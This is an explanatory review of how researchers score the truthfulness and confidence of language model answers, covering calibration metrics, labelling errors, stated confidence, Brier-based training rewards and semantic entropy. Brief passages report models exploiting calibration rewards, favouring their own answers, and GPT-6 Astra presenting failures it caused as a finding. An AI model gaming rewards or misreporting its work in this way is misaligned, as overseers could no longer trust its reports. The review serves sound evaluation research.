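# Methods for estimating the truthfulness and uncertainty of language model answers

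## What is being estimated, and how is an estimate scored?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. The same process produces both true and false answers, and a reader can seldom tell them apart by their wording. Researchers have therefore built methods that give an answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be true. The score can come from the model's own probabilities, a percentage the model writes beside its answer, agreement among repeated answers, activity inside the network, other models, or a search of outside evidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write that a system can use such a score to withhold a doubtful answer, check it, pass the question to a stronger model or hand it to a human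 expert.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Any one of those dates looks like a plain fact when seen alone. Asking again would have revealed the problem here, because the three dates contradict one another. Asking other models might have helped too. The same researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. But repetition can also fail. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one.

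### Truth, probability, variability and honesty

Whether "15 June" is true depends only on when Kalai was born, but the probability that it is true also depends on the evidence available. Someone who has seen only that answer might think it fairly likely. Someone who has seen all three dates cannot give them an average probability above one third, because at most one can be right. A confidence score estimates this probability, so two methods that use different evidence can give the same answer different scores without either being flawed.

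How much a model's output varies is distinct from whether its answers are true. A model asked to name a prime number below 100 may give a different correct answer each time, while the answers about "DEEPSEEK" hardly varied and were all false. Wang and Zhang use separate notation for uncertainty and confidence. An uncertainty score U(x) describes how unstable the model's behaviour is on question x, whereas a confidence score C(x, y) applies to one particular answer y. Many methods compute U(x) and use it as a stand-in for C(x, y). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably, although a model can be uncertain over the whole range of possible answers and still put high confidence in one of them.

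Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also distinguish false answers stated confidently from replies such as "I'm not sure, but maybe". They then divide the confident errors by testing whether rewording the question, without adding hints, brings out the right answer. If some rewording does, the model had usable knowledge and misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible, though another rewording could always overturn that conclusion. When they re-ran 14 published methods on two models, the detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident falsehoods. A detector can therefore get a good average score by catching replies that already expressed uncertainty.

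Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, if it has any. *Truthful AI* (2021) set out the definitions that later work uses. A system is truthful if it states only true things, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or state something true that it internally assesses as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. It counts something as a belief only if the model holds to it across repeated checks, and often no such belief can be found. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that researchers can sometimes read from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. The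 three false birthdays could come from a model with no stored date at all, in which case they contradict no belief and are not lies. Most confidence scores are meant to estimate whether an answer is true, not whether the model is honest.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Uncertainty that comes from the question itself is called aleatoric, and even a perfect model could not remove it. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which has no single answer unless the reader knows which country is meant. Uncertainty is epistemic when the question is clear but the model lacks the fact, as with Kalai's birthday, and more training data or a search can reduce it. Kalai and colleagues tie epistemic uncertainty to how often facts occur in training. They derive a rough lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn from, such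 as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

A model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but look up a fact it doesn't know. Either problem can make its answers to the same question vary, so variation alone does not show which one is the cause. A model can also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and give the same answer every time.

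To measure the effect of ambiguity, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with the key reference removed. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the ambiguous questions. Among the answers they gave, the error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the ambiguous ones. Some of that rise could reflect which questions the models answered, but errors also increased where a model answered both versions: 97 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right.

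The wording of an answer gave little indication that it was wrong or that the question lacked information. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to stripped questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to stripped questions mentioned the missing information or named the person or thing the model had assumed.

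### Sampling, temperature and access

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The system picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop, which ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

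If the system draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same question can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much. With raw scores zᵢ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Near T = 0, the model picks the more likely token almost every time. Wang and Zhang, for instance, draw five answers at temperature 1.0 when a method needs variety, and use 0.1 when it needs a single settled answer. The disagreement among sampled answers therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, so repeated answers at temperature 0.1 are not evidence that the model is right.

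What a method can use also depends on access. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, a description of a software library with more than thirty methods, distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the method can read | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only ("black-box") | the words of one or more answers | a percentage the model writes; agreement among repeated answers |
| Token probabilities ("grey-box") | also the probability of each token | the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is true |
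| Internal states ("white-box") | also the activations inside the network | the output of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those activations |

The choice of method depends on practical limits as well as technical ones. Yaldiz and colleagues could run methods based on internal states on LLaMA-3 8B, whose weights are public, but had to leave those results blank for GPT-4o-mini. Even public weights do not guarantee access to a model's probabilities. Sadi and colleagues tested only open-weight models, but the cloud service that ran them returned empty probability fields on every call, so the researchers had to estimate uncertainty from the text.

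Two operations recur at all three levels. Claim decomposition splits a long answer into single statements that can each be true or false. A majority vote picks the most common answer, either from one model asked repeatedly or from several models.

### Discrimination and calibration

A good confidence score has two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank true answers above false ones. Calibration means that the score matches the fraction of answers that are true, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be true. A score can be good on one property and poor on the other.

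The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a simple reading, which Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write as a probability over pairs. Pick one true and one false answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(the true answer has the higher confidence score),

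with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On this scale the hedging that Sadi and colleagues recorded reached 0.56.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. If bin k holds nₖ of the N answers, with average confidence cₖ and a share aₖ of true answers, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence cᵢ and its outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one:

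Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and it punishes a confident error hardest.

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the outcomes are true, true, false, true and false. The three true and two false answers make six pairs of one true and one false answer. The true answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the true answer at 0.6 paired with the false one at 0.7. The squared distances between confidence and outcome are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.09, which sum to 0.79 and give a Brier score of 0.158. More than half of the sum comes from the false answer at 0.7. With all five answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.66 and the share of true answers is 0.60, so ECE is 0.06.

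Now change the scores and leave the answers alone.

| Confidence scores | AUROC | Brier score | ECE (one bin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.06 |
| Every score halved | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |

Halving well-calibrated confidence scores preserves the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, but the probabilities become far too low. Giving every answer the model's average accuracy as its score achieves a perfect ECE but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be correct. Rescaling can often correct the halved scores, but it cannot recover a ranking from identical ones.

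Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins. If we sort the same five answers into ten bins of equal width, the number Wang and Zhang use, each answer lands in its own bin. ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.34, although the scores and outcomes are unchanged. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, because models that tend to report high confidence leave the lower bins nearly empty. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and answers used to compute it.

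### Labelling answers true or false

All three measures require knowing which answers were true. For multiple-choice questions and sums, a program can check whether the model's answer matches the reference answer, which is called exact match. This is unreliable for open questions because it marks "John F. Kennedy" as false when the reference is "JFK". Older studies scored answers by the words they shared with the reference and counted those above a cut-off as true. In the studies that Santilli and colleagues reviewed, the cut-offs range from 0.1 to 1.0. More recent work tends to use a model judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer, and judges whether the answer is true. Wang and Zhang use exact match for their multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.1 as judge for the rest. Human raters are the usual standard for checking these automatic methods,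 but they are expensive, so samples are small.

Label errors do two kinds of damage. If they fall at random, they pull every method toward 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a share p of flipped labels, which is exact when true and false answers are equally common:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

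If one label in ten is wrong, a method whose real AUROC is 0.80 appears to score 0.74. The score drops further when the model is mostly right. If 90% of its answers are true, half of the answers labelled false are actually true, and the same method appears to score about 0.65 under the more general expression that Santilli and colleagues derive. Strong models' answers to easy questions are therefore a poor test of these methods unless the labels are very accurate.

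Given enough data, random labeling errors leave the order of the methods intact, but errors that share a cause with the confidence score change it. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length is one such cause. The probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so it shrinks as the answer grows, and one common word-overlap measure also gives long answers lower scores. A long true answer then gets a low confidence score and is labeled false, so the method appears to have caught an error. Across four models, four datasets and eight methods, answer length alone looked competitive as a detector under overlap-based labels but came last under labels from model judges. The judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judges, but they caution that researchers should check a judge against people before using it on a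 new task, and that using the same model to produce the confidence score and judge the answers may make the method look better than it is.

Judges also add noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge the measured AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many of the gaps between competing methods. Averaging over four varied judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further. When they chose for each method the labelling rule that most favoured it, a simple score based on the least likely token in the answer ranked in the top three in half of the comparisons, up from an eighth. A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC under one judge is weak evidence that a method is better.

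Human labels can be wrong too, even when raters agree. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters gave the same correctness label to 92.5% of the answers they both scored. But both had misapplied the study's rules in the same way, marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, and an audit changed 247 labels. The test questions can also be flawed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed erroneous and ambiguous questions from SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions.

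Long answers are even harder to score because most of their claims have no reference answer. Yaldiz and colleagues label such claims with an automated procedure that uses Google Search. A method's AUROC on long answers therefore measures how well its scores agree with labels that may be wrong.

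## What do a model's own probabilities and stated confidence reveal?

The cheapest confidence score exists as soon as the model has answered: the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Liu and colleagues write it as

C(x, s) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x),

where x is the question and sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer s. Researchers call this product, or its logarithm, the sequence likelihood.

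Length normalisation keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. It averages the logarithms over the L tokens of the answer:

C′(x, s) = exp[(1/L) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)].

Suppose each token of a ten-token answer has probability 0.9. The product is 0.35 and the normalised score is 0.90. If nine tokens instead have probability 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the normalised score is 0.88. The normalised scores barely differ, even though the first answer involves slight uncertainty about phrasing throughout and the second involves high uncertainty about the one token that decides whether the answer is true.

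A more serious problem is that the model assigns a probability to a string of words, and many strings can state the same fact. A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so either answer scores about 0.5 even though they mean the same thing. An answer also scores about 0.5 when a model splits its probability evenly between two different birthdays for the same person. Liu and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to the tokens most important to the meaning, using either the network's attention values or a second model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. These weights reduce the influence of filler words, but they don't add up the probabilities of different phrasings. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter.

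### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True) in 2022. The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing the question, its answer and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "true". Because the score depends on the probability of one word, the number of ways to phrase the answer affects it much less. In a variant that Liu and colleagues describe, the second prompt lists several sampled answers as options, along with "None of the above", and the scores are the probabilities the model gives to each option.

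Where token probabilities are unavailable, a model can still state its confidence in the text it writes. Wang and Zhang sort stated confidence into forms, which are easiest to compare on a question the model cannot answer, such as Adam Kalai's birthday:

| Form | What a model might write |
|---|---|
| One number | "15 June. Confidence: 0.7" |
| Several candidates | "15 June (0.4), 3 July (0.3), 1 January (0.2)" |
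| Full distribution | "15 June: 0.05, 3 July: 0.04, 1 January: 0.03, none of the above: 0.88" |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not very sure, but possibly 15 June" |

Some prompts ask the model to reason first and then rate its confidence in its answer with a single number. Others ask for several candidate answers, which makes the model consider alternatives and can reduce overconfidence. A prompt can also ask for a full distribution, in which the probabilities must sum to 1. Including "none of the above" as an option accounts for answers the model did not list. If the model can't recall someone's birthday, most of the probability should go to that option.

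Researchers must convert a hedge into a number before they can score it. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. They assign values to phrases by hand, learn them from a small set of labelled answers, or ask another model to interpret the phrase in context. A model produces a stated confidence by predicting text, just as it produces the rest of its answer. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence of any form may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty.

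### How post-training changes calibration

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Early work, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, found that large base models were fairly well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes later findings. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that in post-trained models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the answer's probability. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence was still too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

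Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models to find out which part of the process worsens calibration. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities on the answer letters.

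| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. The template raised ECE by another 0.03. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

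One explanation that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite is the reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and scores the language model's answers during post-training. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. Another explanation, from Xiao and colleagues, is that optimising for human preference concentrates probability on one answer and leaves little for plausible alternatives.

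Asking the models directly for their confidence did not restore calibration. The researchers showed them each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. With the chat template, ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.65 for P(True) and from 0.41 to 0.71 for percentages the models wrote. For every model, the written percentage was worse calibrated than both P(True) and the letter probabilities, which seems to contradict the 2023 result. But the test puts stated confidence at an unusual disadvantage, because three of the four answers shown are wrong and a model that accepts every answer it is shown can give all four 90%, whereas the letter probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

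### Stated confidence in recent models

Newer and larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

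| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser. Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. Flash-Lite came last, behind Google's older 2.5 models.

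ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. That is a lot to rest on two scores that agree to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Some models also refused to reproduce words from copyrighted books, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, so part of their score reflects copyright policy. The human comparison is one person with internet access and a minute per question. Still, the gap between 0.103 and 0.367 is far too large for these details to explain.

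A model that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another. *ConfidenceBench* used short questions, while *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six labs that answered questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. On the clean version of the task, its 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was buried, average confidence was 98.4% and accuracy was 81.4%. The model's stated confidence was too high, and it varied too little to separate true answers from false ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on the clean version and mildly overconfident on the buried one.

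On a proof-completion task, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed more at the highest level of confidence, which matters to anyone who plans to trust only the most confident answers. The error there was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Gemini 3 had an ECE of 0.27, even though it was the second-best model at the task.

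A model can also estimate its chances before it attempts a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It assigned a probability to each and attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about seven times in ten. The model had already excluded conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle, which narrowed the range of difficulty and probably made the rest harder to rank.

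These results cover models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced. The results vary enough between models that it is unsafe to assume a newer model is calibrated on a new task without measuring its calibration on that task.

### Training a model to state its chances

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing, since a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

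Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had the model write a confidence q beside its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

A right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1. At q = 0.5 the two earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

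p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so overstating its confidence lowers the model's expected score as much as understating it by the same amount. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

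Some proper scoring rules can reward a deliberate wrong answer more than an honest attempt. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic penalty is −log q if the answer is right and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. A model with an even chance of being right that honestly states 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it would earn 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring the Brier score, whose penalty never exceeds 1. Under the Brier reward, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

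Other training schemes also use the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the score defined over the tokens that express confidence. The paper proves that this penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the accuracy-minus-Brier reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies schemes where the reward for a right answer varies with confidence, and reports that models exploited the reward on practical datasets.

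The algebra describes a model that has learned its chance of being right on every question. It does not show what a real model learns from a limited set of questions, or whether that carries over to other questions.

### What the training teaches

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested this on ten small open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B. The five datasets contained multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. The models estimated their confidence before answering and answered without reasoning first, so the score reflects whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can check one.

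For each question the researchers computed two quantities from the probabilities on the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of spread that equals log M when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is correct, its accuracy is 0.97, and if not, its accuracy is 0.01, but the consistency is the same.

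The researchers trained each model to predict its own accuracy, using small add-on weights and a linear readout at the end of the network. They used about 90% of the questions for training and tested the models on questions from separate topics. Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy on the test topics was 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. Because the first figure is based on written percentages and the second on the readout, training may not account for the whole gain.

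Much of the 0.73 correlation came from consistency rather than self-knowledge. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Plotted against accuracy, confidence formed a U, because it was high both where the model reliably chose the right option and on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

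The pattern reversed on arithmetic, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the arithmetic test questions were similar to the training questions. Their difficulty fell between the levels used in training, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. They therefore tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset.

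The same trend appeared across 38,581 individual test questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy when questions resembled the training questions, and closer to consistency as they became less similar (r = 0.49). During training, confidence also began to track consistency before it tracked accuracy. When the researchers moved the readout to the middle of the network, confidence still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

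Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model, such as which kinds of sums it does well and which it does badly. This knowledge applies only to the kinds of questions observed. The concentration of the model's own probabilities is available for any question, so it can also be used as a signal on new kinds of questions. This signal usually helps, because a competent model is more often right when it is consistent.

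Confidence training fails on self-consistent errors, the false answers a model gives nearly every time. A model that absorbed a false claim from its training text may be as confident in it as in a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from within the model. Their evidence shows only that training on correct answers did not teach the models they tested to recognise confident errors in unfamiliar subjects. Those models were small, answered without reasoning and ran in a compressed form. Larger models that reason at length might catch more of these errors, but a high average correlation does not show that they do. A confidence score can have a correlation of 0.81 and still be high for many answers that are almost always wrong. A developer who trains confidence on one subject and uses it on another should test it on questions the model consistently gets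 wrong.

### Preference for its own answers

P(True) and stated confidence both rely on a model rating its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the bias this introduces by showing models identical answers, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given them, or in the user's. Average confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with verbal ratings. The increase varied widely between models. With percentages, it was only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.35 for Qwen3 30B. The experiment used every answer option, including ones the model would not have chosen, so placing an answer in the assistant's turn was enough to raise confidence.

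That suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score. This needs no retraining, and it improved average calibration with all three methods. But lowering confidence scores will improve the average calibration of any overconfident model, and does not by itself make the scores better at ranking true answers above false ones.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Models can also miss errors in their own professional work. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong,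 Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the token limit set so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

If a model overrates all its own answers by the same amount, rescaling can correct the scores because the answers stay in the same order. This bias does more harm when the model compares its answer with someone else's, because it can then rank its own answer first even when the other is better.

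## What does disagreement among repeated answers reveal?

Repeated sampling puts the same question to a model several times and computes a confidence score from how much the answers differ, so the model doesn't have to rate its own work. The methods below use these samples to estimate whether an answer is true, rather than to choose an answer by majority vote.

Comparing the answers word for word would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the spread of meanings instead. Their algorithm has four steps:

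1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, and the program records the probability of each answer. The model also answers once at temperature 0.1, and the score should predict whether this settled answer is true.
2. A second model helps sort the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. The program compares each answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
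3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It computes the entropy of those totals over all groups C:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

If the model returns only text, without token probabilities, a discrete version sets P(C) to the fraction of samples in group C. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

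Suppose ten answers about someone's year of birth split into seven for 1975, two for 1980 and one for 1982. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

If the model gives the same false answer ten times, the answers form one group with probability 1. The entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 nats, the same as for ten identical true answers. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case like the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK", in which ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the first answer is true but samples at a higher temperature are false and contradict it.

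Semantic entropy also gives one uncertainty score per question, so in the birth-year example it is 0.80 whether the chosen answer is 1975 or 1982.

### The main early test

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. The models answered without the reference passages that accompany some questions, and GPT-4 judged whether their answers matched the reference answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

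| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with labelled examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 over P(True) is too large to dismiss as noise in the judge's grading, especially since semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But P(True) improved as models grew, so the gap might be smaller for today's models.

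Semantic entropy targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their test counted every kind of wrong answer, including systematic mistakes that the method cannot detect. Because it still did well, they concluded that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but may not hold for models that make fewer arbitrary mistakes.

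### Graphs, kernels and reworded questions

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair means the same thing. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, LLaMA 2 70B answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

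Similarity graphs can represent partial agreement between answers. Each answer is a node, and each pair of answers i and j has a link whose weight sᵢⱼ, usually between 0 and 1, measures their similarity. Wang and Zhang describe two ways to set the weight. One uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another, and averages the probabilities that i entails j and that j entails i. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer.

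The degree of an answer is the sum of its link weights, including a weight of 1 for its link to itself. As *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) explains, answers that agree with many others have large degrees. *LUQ* (2024) gives the uncertainty score for m answers in a form that simplifies to

U = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

or one minus the average similarity. An answer's own degree can also serve as its confidence score, which semantic entropy doesn't provide. In the birth-year example, dividing each degree by ten gives 0.7 for 1975 and 0.1 for 1982.

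Another score uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights and degrees. If every weight is exactly 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, this score equals the number of groups. The three scores respond differently to the same samples:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Degree score | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
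| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 3 |

When the answers fall into clearly separate groups, the eigenvalue score does not depend on whether one answer dominates. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) calls this family of methods implicit clustering, which fairly describes what the table shows.

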